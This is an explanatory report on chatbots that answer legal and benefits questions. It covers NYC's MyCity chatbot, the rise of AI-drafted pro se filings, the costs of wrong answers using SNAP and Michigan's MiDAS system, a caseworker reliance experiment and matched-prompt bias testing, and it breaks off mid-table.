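# Chatbots that answer questions about law and government benefits: the cost of biased answers, the legal duties and the state of testing

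## Who uses chatbots for questions about law and benefits

People now ask chatbots whether a landlord, an employer or a government agency is allowed to do something, and whether they qualify for public benefits such as food assistance. New York City launched an official chatbot for some of these questions in the fall of 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams. The MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, was meant to give business owners an easy way to check the city's rules.

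Following some of its answers would have broken those rules. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, and the local news site THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts what they found. According to the chatbot's answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. When a reporter asked whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, the reply was "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." Quartz compared that reply with the city's website, which explains that discrimination based on a lawful source of income, including rental assistance, has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

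The city kept the chatbot online, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* for the Associated Press a few days after the first story. Adams promised to fix the problems. Officials corrected some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a notice telling users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. Officials had known of the danger in principle. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, as saying "That can't happen to government" about an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit.

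Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down. (A far larger sum, $100 million, appears in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, but that is the bill for the whole MyCity overhaul of online services, which the auditors judged "poorly managed".)

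The city still uses AI in its app for 311, the line for complaints and service requests, which now steers users to an AI-enabled "Smart Search". In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) describes searching for "sewer backup" after a foul smell filled an apartment building at midnight, and not getting the right result. One search is not a measure of the tool's accuracy. Later that month, the Mamdani administration proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose automated customer service systems, let customers reach a person, and avoid answering with irrelevant or incorrect information, according to Sundaram (2026) in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*.

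### Four kinds of tool

MyCity's answers appeared on a city website, so they were clearly the city's. With other tools, it is less obvious whose answers users are getting, which matters because different bodies of law apply to different providers.

Most people start with a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which was built for all kinds of questions and handles one about eviction the same way as one about a recipe. OpenAI is responsible for the product as any seller is, under its contract with the user and under consumer law, which protects buyers from false claims and unfair dealing.

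Paid legal products come from companies that specifically sell help with legal problems, such as Courtroom5, which offers paid plans to people in civil court without a lawyer. Because such a company chose the legal market, it is responsible for what it promises there. It also has to be careful to distinguish general legal information from advice on one person's case, which in most places only a licensed lawyer may give. These products are becoming harder to distinguish from general chatbots. *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* (Ebron, 2026) announced a free Courtroom5 app that works inside ChatGPT and covers all 50 states.

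Public bodies run government chatbots. The 311 search is a current example, and courts are moving in the same direction. Stanford University (2026) describes a project with the Los Angeles Superior Court to test AI checks for errors in eviction cases and referrals to legal help for tenants without lawyers. Administrative law requires public bodies to act within their powers and follow fair procedures. It is less clear whether it helps someone who relied on a wrong official answer.

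The last kind of tool is used by caseworkers who help people apply for benefits. The caseworker types in a question, reads the reply and decides what to tell the applicant. Nava, a US company that builds software for government programmes, developed one such assistant with Imagine LA, a Los Angeles non-profit. The caseworker is trained, and their employer is responsible for the help they give. If that help goes wrong, the most obvious law to apply is negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care where they owed it. Negligence law can also apply to the makers of the other tools.

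### How much people use them

People outside the companies that run chatbots mostly cannot see what users type, so much of the public evidence comes from court papers that some users later file.

Chatbots that answer legal questions have many possible users. Stanford University estimates that 75% of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Federal courts handle far fewer cases but keep better records. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People representing themselves accounted for about 11% of cases for two decades, then 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), self-represented litigants filed 27,370 suits in 2023, 41,490 in 2025 and another 29,323 in 2026 by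 May. The growth came in consumer credit disputes, civil rights complaints and foreclosures, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases.

The rise after ChatGPT's release may have other causes, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused it. They ran a commercial AI-text detector over 200 randomly chosen complaints (the document that opens a lawsuit) for each year from 2019 to 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. But the sample mixes lawyers' complaints with those of people acting without a lawyer, and lawyers' complaints are over-represented.

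Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only people without lawyers, using 12,842 of their federal complaints in civil rights and other cases under federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI prose: sentences of even length, a high density of words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson took the share of complaints since its release that scored above a threshold and subtracted the share of older complaints that did. This left 13.9% of freely drafted complaints and 4.3% of those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose to show. For freely drafted complaints, a looser threshold gives 15.4% and a stricter one 10.3%. These figures are averages over about three years in which the rate was rising, so they probably understate the rate at the end of that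 period.

The highest figure comes from the state court in Santa Clara County, California, where the share of self-represented litigants' complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints in the county also showed them. The study, by researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its RegLab, covered complaints from four state courts and left out debt collection cases.

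The 72% figure is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To address this, the researchers collected nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations, a strong sign of AI, and estimated what share of new complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. This is a sensible fix, and they call the resulting estimates conservative. But Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of Shah and Levy's study, points out that detectors wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers more often than other people's, which inflates the count. It also notes that paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6% in one test, an error that lowers the count.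 The steep rise looks solid, but the exact level doesn't, and 72% should not be read as a national figure because Santa Clara, in the heart of Silicon Valley, is hardly a typical county.

Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, against 70.2% of the unflagged ones, so a few habitual litigants cannot explain the pattern. The flagged plaintiffs also do not seem to be especially poor, since they had court fees waived about as often as the others. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes one user, a software engineering manager at Google named Zhong, who drafted and filed complaints with his son in early 2025. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, calls AI "a game changer".

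The AI-flagged complaints did no better in court than the unflagged ones. Of the cases that have finished, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others, and plaintiffs in both groups rarely won. This does not show that AI made anyone's case worse, because it may have drawn in people whose cases were already weak. Many recent cases are also still open.

Court records provide little evidence about how people use chatbots for benefits questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about food assistance and then applies, or gives up, does not appear in a court file. In federal Social Security cases, the self-represented share fell by 2.31 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, while it rose in most other categories.

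### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot uses a large language model to write its replies. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which the developer sets by training the model on an enormous amount of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers.

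This procedure does not look up statutes. A model can produce a correct rule because the rule appeared often enough in its training text, but it can also produce another state's rule, or last year's, just as fluently. This is a problem for questions such as whether a landlord must accept rental assistance, because the answer varies from place to place within the United States.

With retrieval, the software first searches a chosen set of documents, such as an agency's web pages, for passages that seem to match the question. It then gives the model those passages along with the question, and the model writes its reply. The agency can update a page without retraining the model, and the reply can link to the page so that the reader can check it.

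This helps a good deal, but the answer can still be wrong for several reasons. The search may miss the right page or find one about a different programme. The page may not mention the exception that decides the case. The model may also write something that the passage does not support. The Markup reported in 2024 that the MyCity chatbot drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. Its answer on rental assistance was wrong even though the city had published the correct rule. It is unclear whether the search failed to find that rule or the model failed to use it.

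### How a benefit rule works

Benefit questions are hard for a chatbot because the answer usually has to be calculated, and the person asking rarely supplies all the inputs. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance programme, is an example.

The SNAP calculation starts with the household, meaning the people who live together and normally buy and prepare food together. Spouses who live together count as one household even if they buy and prepare food separately, and so do parents and their children under 22. The household's gross monthly income must generally be no more than 130% of the federal poverty line, and its net income, after deductions, no more than 100%. Households with a member who is disabled or at least 60 years old are exempt from the gross income test, and many states have raised the gross limit for most applicants. The monthly benefit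 is the maximum for that household size minus 30% of net income.

Under the figures that applied in most states in fiscal year 2026, a parent with two children who earns $2,400 a month and pays $1,400 for rent and utilities would receive about $435 a month. The family's income is below the gross limit for three people, which was $2,888. The agency subtracts 20% of earnings ($480) and a standard deduction ($209), which leaves $1,711. It then subtracts the housing costs that exceed half of that amount ($544.50), which leaves a net income of $1,166.50. The benefit is the maximum for three people ($785) minus 30% of net income. If the parent never mentions the housing costs, the calculated benefit is only about $270.

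SNAP eligibility depends on exceptions as well as arithmetic. Students enrolled in college at least half time generally do not qualify unless they meet one of several conditions, such as working 20 hours a week. The exceptions also change. In 2025 Congress extended SNAP's work requirement to adults aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older, but a model's training text contains many pages that describe the old rule.

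Other programmes treat households, income and savings differently. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, determines most applicants' households from their tax returns rather than from who shares meals, so the same family can count as three people for food benefits and four for health care. Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, falls by 55 pence for each extra pound earned above any allowance, and people with more than £16,000 in savings generally cannot get it.

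A chatbot that works through such a rule gives eligibility information, which estimates whether someone is likely to qualify but has no official effect. The agency makes the eligibility decision, a formal grant or refusal that the applicant can appeal, and makes it only for people who apply.

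## Why a wrong answer about law or benefits costs so much

A chatbot's answer can determine whether someone applies for a benefit, pays a demand or moves out of a flat. A question is high-stakes when a wrong answer can cause a serious loss that the person is unlikely to notice or be able to reverse. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes the harm from wrong answers about government services as severe and "likely invisible".

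Not every question about government is like this. Someone who gets the wrong opening hours for a benefits office loses a morning. The case for treating questions about rights and eligibility as high-stakes rests on five claims:

1. The loss is large for the person.
2. The asker cannot check the answer.
3. A false "no" leaves no refusal to appeal.
4. One fault repeats across all users.
5. Unequal errors fall on people with the least margin.

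### How large the loss is

Over a year without the $435 a month, the parent of two in the SNAP example would lose $5,220, equal to 18% of the parent's earnings.

A household can lose far more than the benefit. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used an automated system called MiDAS to look for fraud. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, who had collected unemployment benefits for about six months, that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. In September 2015 it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money, according to the Supreme Court of Michigan's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). Other people had losses that repayment could not undo. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, lists foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies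 and credit checks that people were still failing years later.

MiDAS issued official decisions and started collections, which a chatbot that gives information cannot do. The Michigan case is therefore evidence of what happens to a household that loses a benefit or faces a new debt, but not of how often a chatbot's answer leads to either.

### Whether the asker can check

People ask about a rule because they don't know it, so they cannot check the reply against their own knowledge. Even people who work with the rules are bad at judging replies. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) showed chatbot suggestions on food assistance questions to 94 caseworkers, who had four years of experience on average, and varied how many of the suggestions were correct. How accurate the caseworkers thought the chatbot was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it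 really was.

But the researchers had asked participants not to use Google or other tools. The result shows that reading an answer is a poor way to judge it, but outside an experiment people can also check the agency's website or phone someone. *CRA's online chat services*, from the Canada Revenue Agency, warns that information from the tax agency's generative chatbot may not be fully accurate and advises people to consult "human professionals or other online sources" before they act on it.

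That is sound advice for someone who has a professional to consult, but many people turn to a chatbot because they have nobody to ask. The website helps only if they know what to look for, and a parent who has never heard of SNAP's deduction for housing costs will not search for it. These users can still check an answer, but doing so is slow and difficult.

### What happens after a false "no"

When an agency refuses an application for benefits, it has to tell the applicant, who can appeal. If a person who qualifies doesn't apply because a chatbot told them they were ineligible, the agency makes no decision to appeal, and no official file shows the mistake. Finding out later is often little help, because SNAP, for example, generally pays only from the date of application. A wrong answer can also lead someone to miss a legal deadline. A tenant who wrongly believes they have no defence to an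 eviction may not respond to the court papers, and the landlord can then win by default.

Mistaken beliefs about eligibility keep people from applying for benefits. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, cite earlier research in which about half of the people eligible for SNAP wrongly believed they were ineligible and indicated they would apply if they were sure they qualified. The figure probably describes only eligible people who were not receiving SNAP, since most people who qualify do receive it. It also comes from an older study, so chatbots did not create the problem.

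The right to appeal an official decision may protect people less than it seems. Michigan reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them and said it would refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Some of these people may never have seen the decision against them. Teddy Broe, another claimant in the Michigan case, missed the agency's notices because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency at first rejected his appeal as too late.

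Still, Michigan could find these people because it had a record of each decision. Nobody can find the people a chatbot has turned away unless its operator keeps the conversations and someone reviews them.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how the losses add up. Suppose that 10,000 people who qualify for a benefit ask a chatbot about it, and 5% of them get a false "no". That is 500 people. Suppose that 40% of those 500 never apply as a result, which is 200 people, and that the benefit is worth $180 a month for a year. The total loss is:

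10,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 × $180 × 12 = $432,000

The loss averages $43.20 per asker, but 200 people lose $2,160 each and the other 9,800 lose nothing. The total depends as much on the share of wrongly refused people who give up as on the error rate. If 10% of them never applied, instead of 40%, the total loss would be $108,000. That share should exclude people who would not have applied anyway.

### How one fault repeats

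A fault in a shared system can affect everyone whose case goes through it, while a caseworker who misunderstands a rule misleads only their own clients. In Michigan, the number of people affected by such a fault grew quickly.

Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a summary of a 2019 federal appeals court ruling, gives the claimants' account of how MiDAS worked. The system cross-checked records and used "income spreading", which divides a worker's reported earnings evenly over a period. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, the method would assign them about $460 for every week of the quarter, including the seven in which they earned nothing and claimed benefits. MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain why it had flagged the claim. If the person failed to respond, or ticked any of the statements, the system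 automatically recorded fraud. Benefits stopped at once, and the agency added a penalty of four times the amount and began collecting from wages and tax refunds.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The 70% reversal rate comes from the later review of people who had not appealed, so the two rates measure different things. Counts of the people affected also differ. Carr reports about 40,000 wrongly accused, while *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

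The state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions, the news site Bridge Michigan reported. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In January 2024, a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for the roughly 3,200 people who had joined the class action.

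A chatbot's errors are likely to be less uniform than those of MiDAS, affecting some people who ask a question but not others. MiDAS applied fixed rules, whereas a language model's answers vary somewhat at random and with how a person phrases the question. Gosciak and colleagues give the example of a client who receives a cash gift from a relative. Chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT models will generally answer, correctly, that the gift counts as income, but they can also answer that the client need not report it.

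A shared fault is also easier to repair than a widespread human misunderstanding. An agency can correct one web page in an afternoon, while retraining thousands of employees takes months. But someone has to notice the fault first. In Michigan, the automatic decisions continued for almost two years even though people were receiving demands for money they did not owe. People who are wrongly told "no" have much less reason to complain, because they don't know they have lost anything.

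### Who bears the errors

An overall error rate doesn't show who gets the wrong answers. Suppose the 10,000 askers in the illustrative example belong to two groups of equal size, and the chatbot wrongly turns away 3% of one group and 7% of the other.

| Illustrative group | Eligible askers | Rate of false "no" | People told "no" | People who never apply | Loss over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
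| Group A | 5,000 | 3% | 150 | 60 | $129,600 |
| Group B | 5,000 | 7% | 350 | 140 | $302,400 |
| Both | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 200 | $432,000 |

Group B now bears 70% of the loss, although the total has not changed and a test of overall accuracy alone would give the same result as before.

How much this matters depends partly on who is in Group B. A family without savings may not be able to pay the rent if it misses $180 a month. Jo and colleagues cite research showing that obstacles to enrolling in SNAP have a greater effect on people with lower incomes and worse health, who need the benefit most. It is harder to get to an office without a car, or to apply online without a computer. If a wrong answer adds another obstacle, it will probably harm the same people most.

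The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the group with more errors is also the poorer one, and experiments are needed to show whether chatbots err more often for some groups. There is reason to expect this even from a chatbot that ignores the asker's identity, because the rules are harder to apply to some people's circumstances. In the caseworker experiment, a few questions had answers that depended on details such as the client's age or disability, and caseworkers did worse on those questions with or without a chatbot's suggestions. Where the client's age or gender made no difference to the correct answer, changing it had no significant effect on their accuracy. So a disabled person or someone with irregular self-employed income may get more wrong answers simply because the correct one takes more steps to work out.

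### The cost of a false "yes"

A chatbot gives a false "yes" when it tells someone who does not qualify that they do. In the simplest case, the person applies, the agency checks the facts and refuses, and the person is disappointed and has lost some hours to paperwork. The agency's check corrects the error, whereas a false "no" leaves the agency with no application to check.

A mistake does more harm when the agency doesn't catch it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a SNAP recipient not to report a cash gift or a new source of income, and the agency pays $180 a month too much for a year. The household then owes $2,160, as much as the wrongly discouraged applicant lost in the earlier example, but it has already spent the money on food. Jo and colleagues note that failing to meet SNAP's reporting requirements can end a person's benefits or lead to criminal fraud charges.

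When someone applies for benefits, a false "no" is usually worse than a false "yes", but this does not hold for reporting duties or for the law in general. With legal questions, a false "yes" is often more dangerous, because no official reviews the plan before the person acts on it. An employer who takes a cut of workers' tips because of a chatbot's wrong answer has already broken the law. A tenant who is wrongly told that withholding rent is allowed may face eviction.

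### When the alternative is no help

The argument so far covers the harm from chatbots' errors but leaves out the harm people suffer without a chatbot. This is a serious omission, because for many people the realistic alternative is a phone queue or a guess.

Many people face a legal problem without a lawyer. Stanford University estimates that this happens in 75% of state civil cases. The figure is an imperfect measure of unmet need because it includes people who chose to manage alone and leaves out disputes that never reached a court, such as when a tenant moves out because nobody told them they had a right to stay.

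The evidence on benefit phone lines is more direct. Missouri requires SNAP applicants to complete an interview, but its call centre was so congested that many could not. Some plaintiffs who sued the state had called ten to twenty times without getting through, and callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) recounts from the court record of *Holmes v. Knodell* that, in one month of 2023, the state refused half of all applicants because they had not completed the interview. The state had 200 to 300 employees for all its calls, and estimated that it needed more than 400 for calls alone to answer 80% of them within two minutes.

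SNAP applicants who give up on a call have nowhere else to go, so they call again and make the queue longer, whereas a commercial helpline's customers may take their business elsewhere. Daw and colleagues argue that the standard staffing formula produces staffing levels that are too low because it assumes that callers who hang up won't call back. A chatbot that answered routine questions could shorten the queue but not remove the bottleneck entirely, because federal rules reserve eligibility work, including interviews, for public employees.

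This comparison can change whether a chatbot looks harmful or helpful. In the example, suppose the same 10,000 people would otherwise have relied on friends or their own reading, and 10% of them would have wrongly concluded that they did not qualify. With the other numbers unchanged, they would have lost $864,000. The chatbot still causes a loss of $432,000, but it prevents the $864,000 loss. A person who wrongly believes they are ineligible gains a great deal from a correct "yes", even from a tool that is sometimes wrong.

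### How accurate human help is

Human experts also make mistakes, and the Canadian tax agency's contact centres provide one of the few direct comparisons. The agency also pays benefits such as the Canada Child Benefit. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls and asked general questions to which they knew the answers. Staff accurately answered 56% of questions about benefits, 54% of those about business taxes and only 17% of those about individual taxes, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Only a third of the answers about benefits were complete.

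Callers also waited an average of 31 minutes to reach an agent in the 2024–25 fiscal year, and the system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering the caller an agent. Access has since improved, and by November 2025 the agency was answering 84% of unique callers, according to the Government of Canada's *Service Improvement Request*.

The agency disputes the impression that its staff are usually wrong. Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) points out that the 17% comes from 50 calls and that general questions make up only about a fifth of all calls. The agency's own monitoring, which covers more than 100,000 recordings a year, puts accuracy at 92%. The auditors' findings partly support the agency. In recordings of real calls, they judged 98% of answers about a caller's own benefits account and 89% of answers to general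 benefits questions to be accurate. Their test questions may have been harder than most. But they also found that the agency's monitoring had missed errors, and that accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, against 45% for handling time and keeping to schedule.

A public chatbot has no access to a person's account, so it can answer only general questions. On individual taxes, staff found these the hardest. The auditors put six such questions to Charlie, the agency's older chatbot, and to publicly available AI tools. Charlie got two right and the public tools got five right. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, later told a parliamentary committee that Charlie did poorly on business taxes because it contained only general information about personal income tax, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*. But only two of the six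 questions were about business taxes, so at least two of Charlie's four wrong answers were on other topics. A news report reposted by the AI Incident Database gives more recent accuracy figures of 70% for Charlie and about 90% for a version not yet released.

Six questions are far too few to rank the tools, because one that answers five correctly could have a true accuracy from about 36% to more than 99%. The test does show that a government's own chatbot is not necessarily more accurate than a general one.

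Government agencies also make many errors. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, and that 20% to 40% of decisions in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system are wrong. The 44% may be higher than the share of refused applicants who qualified, because a denial can count as incorrect if it involved a procedural mistake.

None of this shows that adding AI to a caseworker's job improves the result. Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Colorado, where an AI system drafted follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims. The staff liked the system, and it would have looked like a clear success if the trial had only compared the AI-assisted questions with those in the state's old files, which were substantially worse. But other staff in the same trial who worked without AI did equally well.

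### The caseworker experiment

Gosciak and colleagues, one of whom works at Nava Labs, used a control group to measure how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of the people using it. They first built a benchmark of 770 deliberately hard multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They chose topics from federal data on agencies' mistakes, had GPT-4 draft the questions, and had at least two current or former SNAP auditors confirm each answer.

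Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles each answered 45 questions drawn from a subset of the benchmark. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, answered without chatbot suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question that looked like a live chatbot's reply. The researchers had selected these suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at any of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

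Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without suggestions, compared with 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Those who saw suggestions that were 53% to 73% correct scored 8 percentage points higher. The gain was 24 points when the suggestions were 80% to 93% correct, and 27 points when they were 96% to 100% correct. The suggestions made no real difference to speed, with a median of 37 seconds per question against 38.

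Wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate than they were on their own. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone scored 38%. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, which at least three quarters of caseworkers could answer unaided. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy on these by about two thirds, but that estimate is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

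These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help. If a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by 35 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 18, the chatbot helps on average once about 34% of its suggestions are correct. On an easy question that 75% of caseworkers would get right alone, a correct suggestion can add at most 25 points and a wrong one removes about 50, so the chatbot has to be right at least two thirds of the time. A mediocre chatbot can therefore help caseworkers with obscure rules while making them less accurate on familiar ones.

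The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Their scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy but began to level off once that accuracy reached about 80%. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, up from 22% without help. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. The caseworkers reported following the suggestions about 70% of the time, and how often they agreed did not depend significantly on how accurate the chatbot was. They rejected correct suggestions and accepted wrong ones because they could not tell them apart.

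Nava's real chatbot scored 85% on the study's multiple-choice questions, roughly where the plateau begins. It scored 76% when the researchers asked for free-text answers to the same questions, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The experiment's conditions were also favourable because experts had picked the most helpful correct suggestions and nobody had to work out what to type. But the caseworkers reported that only about half of the questions resembled their everyday work, so their 49% understates how well they normally do.

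The results apply only partly to members of the public, because someone asking alone knows less and so is less able to resist a wrong answer, and possibly has more to gain from a correct one. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use chatbots for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility, and should vet and cite what they tell clients. That makes sense if the caseworker then looks up the rule. If the caseworker answers from memory, the client may be worse off, because caseworkers relying on memory alone were right only 22% of the time on the hard questions in this experiment.

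## What counts as a biased answer, and what experiments have found

People use the word "bias" for at least four different faults in a chatbot, and a test for one can miss the others. The SNAP example can illustrate all four. The parent of two asks a chatbot whether the family qualifies for food assistance, and the correct answer is yes, for about $435 a month.

### Four faults with one name

A chatbot can make the same mistake for everyone. If it compares the family's gross income of $2,400 a month with the net income limit of about $2,220 for three people, it will wrongly answer "no" to every parent in this position. Statisticians call any systematic error a bias, even when, as here, the chatbot treats all askers alike. To find this error, a tester needs an answer key but doesn't need to know who is asking.

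A chatbot can also be wrong more often for one group even when nothing in the question reveals who belongs to it. For example, SNAP lets self-employed people subtract business costs from their income. If a chatbot fails to subtract them, people in a group with more self-employed members will more often be wrongly told they don't qualify. To detect this, a tester again needs an answer key, along with questions that reflect each group's real circumstances.

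Two parents with the same income, rent and children can also get different answers to the same question. For example, the chatbot might answer "yes" to a parent whose earlier messages suggest they are a man, and "no" to one whose messages suggest they are a woman. SNAP eligibility does not depend on gender, so one of the answers must be wrong. From here on, "biased answer" means one that differs with the asker's group although the correct answer does not depend on it. A biased answer in this sense is not necessarily unlawful.

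Researchers usually test for biased answers with matched prompts, asking a model the same question and changing only the signs of the asker's identity. The test needs no answer key, so it is easy to run, but a chatbot that tells every eligible parent they don't qualify would pass. Testers also have to choose questions whose correct answer is the same for both groups. A 62-year-old is exempt from SNAP's gross income test and a 40-year-old generally isn't, so giving both the same answer can be wrong.

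The US government's purchasing policy for AI uses "unbiased" in a largely political sense. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to stop federal agencies from buying language models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, set two principles in a memo on December 11, 2025. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put accuracy and objectivity first and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", as quoted by Government Executive (2025). The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as MeriTalk reports. Companies that want federal contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias,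 according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) still said that agencies must enforce the principles.

On the SNAP question, a chatbot with a political slant might calculate the $435 correctly and then add that food assistance discourages work, or that only a heartless country would pay so little. Neither remark would cost the family any money. The truth-seeking principle also applies outside politics, because a false "no" to a factual question is untruthful. But a company could measure its model's political slant thoroughly without ever checking whether men and women get the same answer about SNAP.

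### How the Oxford experiment worked

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) describes a matched-prompt test at Oxford University that covered both law and benefits. Few people state their gender or race before asking about an eviction, but their writing style and topics may give a model clues. The researchers therefore used real conversations to signal users' identities.

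The study used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people chatted with 21 language models and reported their gender, age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Some people chose their own subject, while others were instructed to discuss their values or something controversial.

The researchers then wrote 100 questions about legal rights and 100 about eligibility for US government benefits, as well as sets on medicine, politics and salaries. One legal question asks whether an employer in Austin, Texas, may fire someone for taking medical leave. For each of 50 benefits programmes, they wrote one question whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". Every legal and benefits question includes an instruction to reply with only "yes" or "no".

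Next, they placed each conversation before each question, as if the user had gone on to ask it. That produced 801,100 prompts on benefits and the same number on law for each model. They tested two models that anyone can download, Llama3 with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training) and Qwen3 with 32 billion.

For these questions, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, rather than its written answers, and rescaled the two to add up to 100%. This can reveal a shift too small to change most answers, such as a drop from 90% to 85% "yes".

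Finally, they used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. To isolate gender, for example, they held age, ethnicity and type of conversation constant. They used "mixed" models, which can also account for several conversations coming from the same person or involving the same chatbot. They compared women and non-binary people with men, and other ethnic groups with white people.

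### Two scores that can disagree

Kearney and colleagues summarised the results with a sensitivity score and a bias coefficient. The sensitivity score is the share of test questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between two groups, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The bias coefficient is how much a model's answers favour or disfavour a group, on average, across all the questions in a test.

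The coefficient is measured in log-odds. If the probability of a "yes" is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and higher probabilities have higher log-odds.

An invented four-question test shows how far apart the two scores can be. In this example, the correct answer never depends on gender, and all four differences are statistically significant.

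| Toy question: am I eligible for… | Chance of "yes" for men | Chance of "yes" for women | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | 50% | 60% | +0.41 |
| Help with heating bills | 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| Help with childcare | 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| Help with rent | 50% | 45% | −0.20 |

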